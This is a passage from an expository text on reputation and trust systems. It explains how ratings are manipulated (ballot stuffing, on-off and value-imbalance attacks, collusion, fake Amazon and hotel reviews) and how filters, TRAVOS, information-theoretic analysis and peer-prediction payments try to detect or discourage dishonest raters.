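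EigenTrust's defence is a small set of *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's designers. At every update the system takes a fixed share *a* of all trust and hands it to them:

new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) · Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ · *t*ᵢ + *a* · *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is peer *j*'s share of the pre-trust, which is zero for ordinary peers. In the walker picture, there is a chance *a* at each step of jumping back to a pre-trusted peer, so no trap holds the walker for long. With *a* = 0.2 and A as the only pre-trusted peer, the final values satisfy:

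- A = 0.2 + 0.8 · B
- B = 0.8 · 0.9 · A
- C = 0.8 · (0.1 · A + D)
- D = 0.8 · C

The solution is A = 0.472, B = 0.340, C = 0.105 and D = 0.084. The colluders end with about 19% of the trust instead of all of it, which is still a lot given that A gave C only 0.1. If C had sent its trust back to A instead of to D, it would have finished with 4.4%, so passing trust back and forth has more than quadrupled the colluders' share. Raising *a* to 0.5 reduces the share to 6.5%, but then half of all trust at every update comes from the choice of pre-trusted peers and not from anyone's experience. That choice matters, because if C were the pre-trusted peer, the colluders would again end with all the trust.

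Because a peer could lie about its own score, several other peers, assigned by a hash function, calculate it and settle any disagreement by majority vote. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores stabilized in fewer than ten updates. To download a file, a peer picks at random among those that offer it, with a probability proportional to their scores. It can also combine the global scores with its own local trust, to avoid a peer that has cheated it but treats everyone else well.

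Kamvar and colleagues tested the scheme on a small simulated network, with a standard setup of 60 good peers, 3 pre-trusted ones and 42 malicious ones. The malicious peers connected to the busiest parts of the network, so they received many requests. When 40% of peers were malicious and colluding, about 87% of downloads were fakes if peers chose sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were fakes, mostly because good peers also passed on bad files by mistake. These runs assumed that majority votes on scores gave the correct result, which a colluding group of over 40% could prevent.

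EigenTrust did less well against peers that behaved well part of the time. In a network of 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the malicious peers did the most harm when they sent authentic files half the time, and 28% of downloads were fakes. Its designers also concede that it doesn't deal with a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 requests. It also doesn't stop an attacker who keeps creating new peers, because it reserves 10% of downloads for peers with a score of zero so that newcomers can get started. The designers suggest making new identities harder to create.

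The most efficient attack exploited the assumption that good providers are honest raters. Some malicious peers acted as spies. They sent only authentic files, earned high scores, and gave all their trust to partners that sent only fakes. With about 500 authentic uploads, the attackers got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, twice as many as malicious peers that behaved well only part of the time achieved with the same number of authentic uploads. EigenTrust keeps no separate score for a peer's honesty as a rater, so recommending bad peers does not lower a spy's score.

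## How can ratings be manipulated?

The spies that defeated EigenTrust broke none of its rules. Many attacks on reputation systems likewise consist of ordinary dealings and ratings, and don't require breaking into the computers that hold the scores.

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, divide a reputation system into three parts that an attacker can corrupt. The *formulation* is the rule that turns evidence into a score, the *calculation* is the way computers carry out the rule, and the *dissemination* is the way the score reaches relying parties. They sort attacks into five classes:

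| Attack | What the attacker does | What it corrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Falsely raises its own score | Formulation, sometimes also calculation or dissemination |
| Slander | Reports false data to lower someone else's score | Formulation |
| Whitewashing | Lets its score fall, then restores it, often by returning under a new name | Formulation |
| Orchestrated attack | Works with others, combining several strategies | Formulation, sometimes also calculation or dissemination |
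| Denial of service | Stops the system from computing or delivering scores | Calculation and dissemination |

The classes overlap. Hoffman and colleagues count it as whitewashing when an agent earns a good record and then cheats, even if it never changes its name, because its earlier good conduct masks the cheating. Unlike slander, this can happen even when every rating the agent receives is true.

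### False ratings

Using false ratings to promote oneself is called ballot stuffing, and using them to slander others is called bad-mouthing. The table shows how ten false ratings change the beta score of an agent with a short record and of one with a long record.

| Honest record (good / bad) | Score | With 10 false good ratings | With 10 false bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
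| 80 / 20 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

False ratings change a score less when an agent has a long record, so newcomers are the easiest to promote or ruin. If an agent has a good score, false bad ratings (bad-mouthing) also move it further than false good ratings (ballot stuffing), because the score has more room to fall than to rise. For example, an agent with 9 good and 9 bad ratings has a score of 0.5 and needs 80 false good ratings to reach 0.9. An agent with 17 good ratings and 1 bad one has a score of 0.9, and 16 false bad ratings bring it down to 0.5. An agent competing with a well-rated rival may therefore need fewer false ratings to lower the rival's score than to raise its own.

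False ratings also make an agent's reputation seem more certain than it is. The 80 extra ratings cut the first agent's uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.02, so a relying party that rejects agents with too few ratings would now accept it.

Forgetting old evidence makes ratings easier to manipulate. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an agent that has failed at every step for a long time has a score of 0.083. Seven false good ratings in a row lift it above 0.5, however long its history of failure. Hoffman and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to recent bad reports catches cheats sooner, but also lets attackers shut out honest agents if the system has no protection against false reports.

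A designer can prevent slander by counting only good ratings, but honest raters then can't warn anyone about an agent that promotes itself falsely. Making the score less sensitive to bad ratings causes a similar problem, because a real cheat keeps a good score for longer.

Requiring proof of a transaction stops attackers from inventing ratings, but colluders can carry out real transactions with each other. Hoffman and colleagues cite Maze, a file-sharing system where colluding users could produce genuine transactions, and so good ratings, faster than honest users did. Irissappane and Zhang, in *Trust in Online Communities*, describe another tactic, in which raters judge a seller honestly on some criteria, such as punctuality, and lie about others.

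An attacker can also target the raters. Many systems give more weight to raters with good scores, so a cheat can give false bad ratings to the people who complained about it, and their complaints then count for less.

### True ratings that mislead

In an *on-off attack*, an agent behaves well until its score is high, cheats, and then behaves well again. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a long good run tops out at *r* = 10 and a score of 0.917. One act of cheating changes the totals to *r* = 9 and *s* = 1, and the score falls to 10/12, or 0.833. After *n* more good dealings, the bad outcome still counts for 0.9^*n*, so the score is:

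(11 − 0.9^*n*) / 12

The agent's score passes 0.9 once 0.9^*n* is below 0.2, which takes 16 dealings. The agent can then cheat again. If relying parties accept any score above 0.8, it can cheat in one dealing out of every twelve without its score ever dropping below their limit.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) prove that for FIRE, Regret, Yu and Singh's model, and a family of probabilistic models, a malicious agent can always find a cycle of cooperating and cheating that exploits the model indefinitely. They also prove that no single fixed cycle can exploit another model, AER, forever.

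Whether an agent gains from cheating depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose each honest deal earns *v*, and the agent values a deal one step ahead at a fraction *d* of the same deal today. If relying parties never deal with a known cheat again, one act of cheating costs the agent all its later honest deals:

*v*·*d* + *v*·*d*² + *v*·*d*³ + … = *v*·*d* / (1 − *d*)

Cheating is profitable if *G*, the extra gain beyond the honest profit on the same deal, is larger than this sum. With *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the threshold is 9. It rises to 99 for a more patient agent with *d* = 0.99 and falls to 1 for an agent with *d* = 0.5. An agent about to leave the market has no future deals to lose, so any extra gain is enough. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this the exit problem and note that it affects most systems.

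The threshold also assumes that the punishment lasts forever, but in a system that forgets old ratings, it ends. Suppose the agent earns half its usual profit until its score is back above 0.9. It then loses 0.5 on each of 16 deals, a loss with a present value of about 3.7, so forgetting lowers the threshold from 9 to about 3.7.

The same condition explains the *value-imbalance attack*, in which a seller builds its record on small deals and cheats on a large one. Suppose a seller's goods usually sell for $4, of which $1 is profit, and *d* is again 0.9. If the seller takes the $4 and ships nothing, it gains an extra $3, much less than the $9 it would lose. If it can sell something for more than $12 at the same profit margin and not deliver it, the extra gain is over $9, so cheating is more profitable than delivering.

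If a seller builds up a high rating on small sales and then defrauds a buyer on a large one, a score that ignores prices barely drops. Fifty honest $4 sales give a beta score of 0.98, and one undelivered $200 item lowers it only to 0.96. If each $4 of a sale's price counts as one outcome, the same fraud lowers the score to 0.5. The lower score warns later buyers, but the buyer who lost $200 saw a score of 0.98 under either rule.

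Sellers can also exploit the delay between cheating a buyer and receiving a bad rating, which Kerr and Cohen call *reputation lag*. A buyer who pays in advance learns only days later that nothing is coming, and until then the seller keeps its old score. For the $4 seller, staying honest forever is worth $10 in today's money, counting the current deal. Cheating one buyer brings in $4, and cheating two in a row brings in $7.60. If there is time to cheat a third before the first complaint arrives, the total is $10.84, which is more than the seller would earn by staying honest.

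*Trust Management in Online Communities* (Jøsang, 2010) describes another form of manipulation, *discrimination*, in which a provider serves one group well and another badly. A supplier that always satisfies its 90 large customers and always fails its 10 small ones has a beta score of 0.89. This score misleads small customers even though all 100 ratings are honest.

### Attacks by groups, and attacks on the service

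In an orchestrated attack, colluders divide these tactics among themselves. Hoffman and colleagues describe an *oscillation attack*, in which one team behaves well while another cheats. The well-behaved team earns good scores and uses them to slow the fall of the cheating team's scores. When the cheating team's scores become too low to be useful, the teams swap roles. Such groups are hard to recognise because their members may have no visible dealings with each other. For example, one colluder may slander people who gave a second colluder a bad rating, without ever dealing with or rating that colluder.

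A denial-of-service attack makes scores unavailable, for instance by overloading a central server, without changing the ratings themselves. The harm depends on what those who rely on the scores do without them. A person can postpone a purchase, but Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a network that routes data along the most trusted paths. The network must keep sending data even without the scores, so malicious machines can rejoin the routes.

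### What cheats earned in a simulated market

Researchers had often tested trust models against sellers that cheat at random. To see how the models would do against sellers that cheat deliberately, Kerr and Cohen simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers for 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the tactic under test. All sellers offered the same product at the same price, a quarter of which was profit, and buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them.

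They attacked five models:

- Tran and Cohen's model, in which buyers learn only from their own experience.
- The beta reputation system, with every report at full weight.
- TRAVOS, which also uses the beta distribution but discounts each rater according to the accuracy of its earlier reports.
- Yu and Singh's model, which combines a buyer's own experience with reports found through referrals.
- Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design. A seller must put up "trust units" in proportion to the price of each sale, gains units if it delivers and loses them if it cheats.

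The simulation favoured the defenders in one respect, because buyers always reported honestly and each could get reports from all the others. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's profit over the last 500 days, so anything above 100 means cheating was more profitable.

| Tactic | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
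| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Several at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

In the reputation-lag attack, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. The beta system and TRAVOS resisted this attack, apparently because their buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to unknown ones. Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because a seller needs more trust units for a larger sale and cannot easily build them up through small ones. It did badly whenever sellers could open new accounts, because each account started with units the seller had not earned.

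Re-entry means cheating from the first sale, then abandoning the account and opening another. Under the beta system, sellers who did this sold only 57% as much as honest sellers, but they earned more than twice as much because they kept the whole price, while honest sellers kept a quarter of it as profit. The advantage depends on the profit margin. If half the price were profit, the same sales would earn them only 14% more than an honest seller. The set-up also helped them, because they could advertise all 1,000 products without having to deliver any, while an honest seller offered at most 10.

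In proliferation, a tactic that was new to the literature, a seller opens many accounts and offers the same goods through each. If nine of the ten offers for a product come from one seller and the buyer has no reason to prefer any of them, that seller gets the sale 90% of the time. The seller can do this while delivering every order, as it did in this test, which gives buyers no reason to complain. When a dishonest seller uses proliferation, buyers seldom meet an honest one and take longer to learn whom they can trust.

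The last row shows that a cheat does not need to know which model it faces. Kerr and Cohen's sellers used every tactic except proliferation at the same time, under different accounts. Accounts whose tactic failed made few sales, at no cost to the seller.

TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta system against every tactic in the table, though it did slightly better against random cheating. Its buyers discounted raters until they had proved accurate, and when all raters are honest, this only delays useful warnings. A buyer with enough experience of a seller also stopped listening to others, so it missed their warnings when the seller changed. These are drawbacks of discounting, but a market with lying raters would also show its benefit.

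The tables report one run for each case, though Kerr and Cohen say the results varied little between runs. Two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, far more than in most markets, so the percentages don't indicate how much a cheat would earn on a real site. The results do show that each model had exploitable weaknesses, which the attackers found with untuned settings.

### Fake reviews of hotels

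Manipulation is harder to measure in a real market, because a convincing fake review looks like an honest one. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared two travel sites instead of trying to identify individual fakes. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

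In October 2011, researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large American cities. The average hotel scored 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. This difference alone doesn't prove manipulation, since the two sites may attract different travellers. The researchers tested whether the gap was larger for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbours did.

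Independent hotels with small owners can be expected to cheat the most. A fake review helps only the hotel it praises or the neighbours of the hotel it attacks, but if the fraud comes to light, every hotel with the same owner can suffer. A large owner therefore risks more future business for the same gain. When an executive at one hotel in the Irish Lynch group solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

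Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner has seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel next door to an independent hotel with a small owner has six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site, including 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two.

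False reviews in these numbers would change an average hotel's score only modestly. Among 120 reviews, seven false five-star reviews would raise the score from about 3.43 to 3.52, and six false one-star reviews would lower it from about 3.65 to 3.52. Changes of this size could still change which of two similar hotels ranks higher.

The estimates rest on the assumption that users of the two sites do not differ in how they feel about independent hotels or hotels with such neighbours. The researchers controlled for the hotel's age, class, location and other features, but they could not rule out every such difference. The estimates also measure only extra fakes relative to other hotels, so the total is higher if chain hotels post some too.

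The data predate language models that can write a convincing review at almost no cost. These models save an attacker the work of writing, but on a site with Expedia's rule, the attacker must still pay for a night's stay.

### A market for fake reviews

Many Amazon sellers have found positive reviews worth paying for. They use private Facebook groups to recruit people who buy the product, leave a positive review and receive compensation. The resulting review is false even though it is a *grounded rating*, meaning one tied to a transaction that a third party can verify.

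For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had research assistants join the social media groups where fake reviews are traded. The assistants recorded about 1,500 products over nine months. The full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews*, reports that some sellers bought fake reviews for products that already had many reviews and high ratings.

After recruiting began, the average rating a product received each week rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks, but the products stayed higher in Amazon's search results for several weeks.

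Many sellers who recruited fake reviewers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not explain all of the improvement in sales rank. In March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little benefit from them, while similar sellers who recruited at other times kept their fake reviews. By comparing the two groups, He and colleagues estimate that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

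Economists have disagreed about how much harm fake reviews do. In a 2006 model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, producers of good products can have a stronger reason to promote them than producers of bad ones. In that case, fake reviews work like advertising and leave buyers better off. Mayzlin reached the opposite conclusion in a model from the same year, in which producers of worse products spend more on fake reviews.

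The Amazon data support Mayzlin's model. In the eight weeks after recruiting stopped, average weekly ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1, and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially. Some of this change occurred because genuine complaints make up a larger share of reviews once the paid praise ends. But 4.1 is also below the 4.3 that products averaged before recruiting began, which suggests that the fake reviews had drawn in customers who were then disappointed. One-star reviews increased most for young products, which gives little support to the idea that sellers mainly use fake reviews to get good new products noticed.

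## Can dishonest ratings be detected or discouraged?

In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, all buyers reported honestly, so discounting their ratings only delayed useful warnings. When some raters lie, a reputation system can try to identify them, or it can pay raters in a way that makes honesty the better choice.

### Filtering out the minority

The simplest test for a liar is disagreement with everyone else. Andrew Whitby, Audun Jøsang and Jadwiga Indulska added such a filter to the beta reputation system in 2004. As Irissappane and Zhang describe it, the filter works like this:

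1. Add up all the ratings of an agent and compute its overall score.
2. Take each rater's own ratings of that agent and compute the beta distribution they imply. Find the range between its 1% and 99% points.
3. If the overall score lies outside a rater's range, exclude that rater.
4. Recompute the score from the remaining raters and repeat until the filter excludes nobody else.

Suppose ten raters have each dealt ten times with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Honest raters report eight good outcomes and two bad, which gives a range of 0.43 to 0.96. Liars report ten bad outcomes, which gives a range of 0 to 0.34. The table shows the results when the filter tests all ten against the same overall score.

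| Honest raters | Liars | Score before filtering | Raters excluded | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.56 | The liars | 0.79 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | All ten | No ratings left |
| 3 | 7 | 0.25 | The honest raters | 0.01 |

The filter corrects the score almost perfectly when liars are a minority, but when they are the majority, it removes the only accurate reports and makes the score worse. Even where most people are honest, most of the raters reporting on a particular agent may not be. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) point out in *TRAVOS* that if no honest rater has dealt with an agent yet, the only reports about it will come from parties with a reason to lie.

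A minority can also get past the filter by lying less. If the three liars in the first row report five good outcomes and five bad ones, their range extends to about 0.81, which is above the overall score of 0.71. The filter therefore keeps them, even though they have lowered the score by 0.08.

Raters with short records are even harder to exclude. A single bad rating gives a range that reaches 0.90, so the filter cannot exclude that rater unless the agent's overall score is above 0.90. On a site like eBay, where most pairs trade only once, the filter would usually have just one rating from each buyer about a given seller. An attacker with many identities could also submit one bad rating from each.

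Other filters group the raters. Irissappane and Zhang describe an early method by Chrysanthos Dellarocas that splits an agent's ratings into a high cluster and a low cluster and discards the high one. This removes ballot stuffing but not bad-mouthing. A later method, iCLUB, keeps only the raters who fall in the same cluster as the relying party's own ratings. If the relying party has never dealt with the agent, iCLUB compares ratings of other agents.

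### Checking reports against later experience

TRAVOS doesn't ask whether a rater agrees with other raters. It checks what happened the last few times the relying party heard something similar from that rater. The relying party starts with its own direct evidence, and asks for reports only if that evidence leaves it too unsure. It then processes each report in three steps:

1. Convert the report into a beta score and see which of five equal intervals, or bins, it falls in. A report of eight good outcomes and two bad ones gives 0.75, which falls in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8.
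2. Find every earlier dealing that followed a report from the same rater in the same bin. Count how many went well and how many went badly, and compute the beta distribution for those counts. The rater's accuracy is the share of that distribution that lies inside the bin.
3. Shrink the report towards complete ignorance in proportion to the rater's inaccuracy, then add what is left to the relying party's other evidence.

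A new rater has no earlier dealings to judge by, so the distribution is flat, a fifth of it lies in each bin, and the rater's accuracy starts at 0.2. The report of eight good outcomes and two bad then counts as only 0.8 outcomes. If seven of ten earlier dealings that followed similar reports went well, the accuracy rises to 0.54 and the same report counts as about three outcomes.

Like discounting in subjective logic, the third step limits how much weight a rater can gain by exaggerating its experience. If the rater with an accuracy of 0.54 reports 800 good outcomes and 200 bad ones, those 1,000 outcomes count as fewer than nine.

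Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS against the majority filter in a simulation with 20 raters and 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A relying party with no direct evidence had to estimate every rate. Lying raters reported the reverse of what they had seen, so a score of 0.9 became 0.1.

In the populations with liars, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the filter's. TRAVOS's error also fell as the relying party gained experience with the raters, while the filter's stayed the same because the filter doesn't learn. Both methods did better than guessing 0.5 for every provider when half the raters lied, but worse than that guess when all of them lied, though the lies affected TRAVOS less.

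The filter did slightly better than TRAVOS in one case, when every rater was honest but imprecise and the relying party had dealt with each fewer than ten times. The reports were too high as often as they were too low, so averaging them worked well, and TRAVOS discounted them more than necessary.

Learning about raters also takes time. In another test, half the raters lied and the relying party had only ten past dealings with each. Adding their reports to its direct evidence made its estimates temporarily worse than using direct evidence alone. This did not happen with 20 past dealings per rater. Few relying parties on a large site will hear from the same stranger 20 times and deal with the rated agent each time.

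Other models also use later experience to adjust how much they trust a rater. *The State of the Art in Trust and Reputation Systems* (Noorian and Ulieru, 2010) describes a version of FIRE that sets a tolerance for the difference between a witness's rating and the agent's actual performance, and trusts the witness less as the difference grows. Yu and Singh's model lowers a rater's weight after a misleading report. It distinguishes raters who reverse the truth from those who exaggerate in one direction.

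### Honest until it matters

The liars in the TRAVOS test lied every time, which makes them easy to identify. A more careful liar would tell the truth until a lie brought a large gain. TRAVOS assumes that behaviour does not change, an assumption that Teacy and colleagues acknowledge is often unsafe.

Suppose a rater recommends excellent agents, and 20 dealings on its advice all go well. TRAVOS now puts the rater's accuracy in the top bin at 1 − 0.8²¹, or about 0.99. The rater then recommends an agent that always cheats, claiming 50 good outcomes and no bad ones. TRAVOS counts this report as nearly 48 outcomes and gives the cheating agent a score of about 0.98.

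The relying party discovers the lie after its first dealing with the cheat, but with 20 good dealings and one bad one on record, the rater's accuracy falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. It takes five such lies to bring it below 0.5. This is the on-off attack again, carried out by a rater instead of a provider.

The bins provide some protection. Accurate praise builds a rater's accuracy only in the top bin, so the rater would start at 0.2 if it reported that a competitor was terrible. To be believed when it attacks someone, it first has to give accurate warnings about bad agents, and the relying party can confirm each warning only if it deals with the agent anyway.

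### The case against filtering

In *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) argue that it is a mistake to discard a report because it contradicts everything else, even though they accept that such a report is more likely to be a lie. "Endogenous discounting" means judging a report by how far it departs from the other reports or from the relying party's own experience. They compare it to a buyer ignoring warnings about a seller because that seller has not cheated him yet.

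They argue that a correct calculation already allows for the chance that the rater is lying. Suppose the agent's quality has ten possible levels. Each rater names the true level with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong levels at random. The relying party is 90% sure that the agent is at level 8 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other levels. Then a rater reports level 1.

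Bayes' rule multiplies each level's prior probability by the chance of hearing that report if the level is correct. Applying it lowers the probability of level 8 from 90% to 83% and raises that of level 1 from 1% to 9%. The report's conflict with the prior limits its influence even without a filter. If a second independent rater also reports level 1, the two levels become equally likely, at 48% each. A filter that discards any report naming a level with a probability below 5% would have rejected both reports, leaving the relying party 90% sure of level 8.

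Filtering also makes the result depend on the order in which evidence arrives. In one of Muller and colleagues' simulations, two low reports lead the filter to reject a later high one. If the relying party first has a good experience with the agent, the filter rejects the two low reports and accepts the high one.

Early errors can be hard to correct. In the set-up studied, there is a 1 in 36 chance that the first two raters both name the same wrong level. If they do, the filter tends to reject accurate reports and accept misleading ones, and the error in the estimate grows exponentially with the number of reports.

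The filter did much less harm in practice. Over 10,000 simulated decisions, it rejected correct reports in 15–20% of cases, but when ten reports were available, it changed the decision in fewer than 10%. Relying parties that used the filter earned consistently less than those that did the full calculation, but much more than those that ignored recommendations.

Muller and colleagues include TRAVOS among the methods they criticize, although Teacy and colleagues explicitly contrast it with such methods. TRAVOS judges a rater by comparing the rater's earlier reports with what followed, not by whether the current report fits, so the criticism applies much better to the majority filter.

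The proof assumes that the relying party knows how likely each rater is to be honest, which is what filters are meant to find out, and that the raters do not collude. If the two raters who reported level 1 had agreed to do so, the second report would have added nothing, and counting both would have been a mistake. Muller and colleagues argue, but do not claim to have proved, that simple filters also fail against colluders, because a group can agree on similar ratings and appear to be the majority. They recommend using clustering methods to look for colluding groups instead.

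### The most damaging lies

Designers usually test their systems against raters who always praise, always criticise or always reverse the truth. A rater who always reverses the truth is useful, because anyone who notices the pattern can reverse its reports. BLADE, a model that Irissappane and Zhang describe, learns to reinterpret raters in this way. The most damaging liar is one whose reports give the relying party as little information as possible.

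Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, worked out what such a liar would do if it acted alone. Suppose each rater has had *n* dealings with an agent, so the true number of good ones is somewhere from 0 to *n*, and a share *p* of raters are honest. To make reports worthless, the liars must make every false number as likely to appear as the true one. The true number appears with probability *p* because of the honest raters, so each of the *n* false numbers must also appear with probability *p*. The liars produce only 1 − *p* of the reports, so this requires:

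*n* · *p* ≤ 1 − *p*, or *p* ≤ 1 / (*n* + 1)

If each rater has had five dealings, reports carry some information as long as more than one rater in six is honest, even if most raters are dishonest. If the honest share is below one in six, liars who want to make the reports worthless must sometimes tell the truth, because otherwise the relying party could rule out whatever they report.

A report that carries some information may still carry very little. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. With five dealings, an honest report carries 2.58 bits. If half the raters are honest and the others lie in the most damaging way, the average report carries 0.42 bits.

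Wang and colleagues also built a method that calculates trust by assuming that dishonest raters tell the most damaging lies. In simulations it was more accurate than TRAVOS, BLADE and a third model, both against those lies and against a range of random lying strategies. The main tests gave every method the true share of honest raters, which someone relying on the ratings in practice wouldn't know. The method still improved on TRAVOS when it used TRAVOS's own estimates of honesty instead.

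*Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to groups. Each of *m* raters is equally likely to have a good or bad opinion, and *k* of them collude. The relying party knows *k* but not who the colluders are. Since the colluders can change at most *k* ratings, the relying party can rule out any set of true opinions that differs from the reported ratings in more than *k* places. The worst attack makes all the remaining sets equally likely.

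With four raters, two of them colluders, the relying party starts with 16 possible sets of opinions, or four bits of uncertainty. Zero, one or two of the ratings could be false, which leaves 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 possibilities, so the ratings remove only log₂(16/11), or 0.54 bits. The colluders keep this figure so low by each telling the truth 3/11 of the time. If both always lied, six possibilities would remain and the ratings would remove 1.42 bits.

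When ten of 30 raters collude, the worst attack leaves 4.34 of the 30 bits. Ten liars acting independently could reduce the 30 bits to 4.38, so coordination adds little. With 20 colluders, only 0.03 bits remain.

These figures measure how well the relying party can recover each rater's opinion. Wang and colleagues note that a real relying party will usually know more about the agent than their analysis assumes. For example, if 20 honest raters all had the same good experience, their agreement reveals far more about the agent than 20 unrelated opinions would. The analysis also assumes that honest raters never make mistakes and that the number of colluders is known. An attacker who can add fake raters at will can make any estimate of that number wrong.

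In a follow-up paper, *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks*, Muller, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that blocking suspicious raters can reduce robustness but not improve it. Keeping a doubtful report does no harm if the relying party weights it correctly, but a party that can't estimate the right weight may still be safer discarding it.

### Paying for honest reports

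Detection doesn't help against a rater's first profitable lie. An alternative is to pay raters so that lying costs them money, but this is difficult because nobody can check whether a buyer was really satisfied. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It pays each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report on the same agent.

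Suppose an agent is good with probability 0.5. A good agent satisfies 90% of its clients and a bad one 30%. A satisfied client should think it more likely that the agent is good, and so that the next client will be satisfied too:

- After a good experience, the agent is good with probability 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, and another client is satisfied with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.
- After a bad experience, the agent is good with probability 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, and another client is satisfied with probability 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375.

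The rater reports only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". The system turns this into a prediction, 0.75 or 0.375, of a second rater's report, which counts as 1 or 0. It pays the first rater 1 minus the squared error. The table shows the expected payment if the second rater is honest.

| Actual experience | Reports the truth | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Dissatisfied | 0.77 | 0.63 |

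Honesty is better by 0.14 in both cases. A dissatisfied rater should say so, even though it expects most raters to be satisfied overall, because its own experience has changed what it expects of this agent.

The payments have to outweigh whatever a rater can earn by lying. If a seller offers $5 for a false report, each unit of score must be worth more than $5 / 0.1406, or about $35.60. The system can subtract the lowest possible score, 0.4375, from every score without changing anyone's incentives. Even then, it would pay honest raters nearly $13 per report on average, which is more than many goods on an auction site cost.

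### When raters agree to lie

Two honest raters earn 0.79 each on average. If both always report "satisfied", each predicts a 0.75 chance that the other will report "satisfied". Both predictions come true, so each rater earns 1 − 0.25², or 0.94. Collusion therefore earns them more than honesty. It is also stable, because a rater who breaks the agreement by reporting "dissatisfied" earns only 0.61.

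Raters can have a reason to lie even without agreeing to do so. A dissatisfied rater that suspects the other rater always reports "satisfied" may do best by lying. With these numbers, it should tell the truth only if it thinks the other rater is at least 70% likely to be honest. A minority of paid reviewers could therefore give everyone else a financial reason to copy them.

In *Collusion-resistant, incentive-compatible feedback payments*, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings (2007) use optimisation to find payments that reward honesty more than chosen forms of collusion. They compare each rater's report with those of several other raters instead of one.

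In a simple example with four raters, each rater's payment depends on what the other three report. A report of "satisfied" earns 1 if exactly two of the other three also report "satisfied", and a report of "dissatisfied" earns 1 if exactly one of the other three reports "satisfied". Otherwise the payment is 0. With the same agents as before, a satisfied rater expects 0.23 for telling the truth and 0.13 for lying, and a dissatisfied rater expects 0.39 for telling the truth and 0.20 for lying. If all four always give the same report, they earn nothing.

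But ruling out one form of collusion can leave others that pay just as well. If three of the four raters always report "satisfied" and the fourth always reports "dissatisfied", the three earn 1 each and the fourth earns nothing. By taking turns in the losing role, all four average 0.75, compared with 0.29 for honesty. They can also beat honesty without assigning roles if everyone reports at random with even odds, which gives each an expected 0.375.

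Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use several tasks instead. In a simple version, two raters each rate many agents. A rater earns 1 if both give the same report on the same agent, and loses 1 if its report on one agent matches the other rater's report on a different agent. Honest raters' reports match 70% of the time for the same agent and 52% of the time for different agents, so each rater expects to earn 0.18. Raters who always report "satisfied" match every time in both comparisons, so the gain and loss cancel and they earn nothing.

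Unlike the original method, this version doesn't require the system to know how common good agents are. However, it rewards any agreement that is specific to an agent, whether or not it concerns quality. If half the agents have names starting with A to M, and both raters report "satisfied" only for those agents, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is nearly three times the honest payment, and they can earn it without dealing with any of the agents.

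In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had online participants play a repeated game with peer-prediction payments. The players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information, while most players without these payments were consistently truthful. Adding the payments can therefore make reports less truthful when honesty takes no extra effort.

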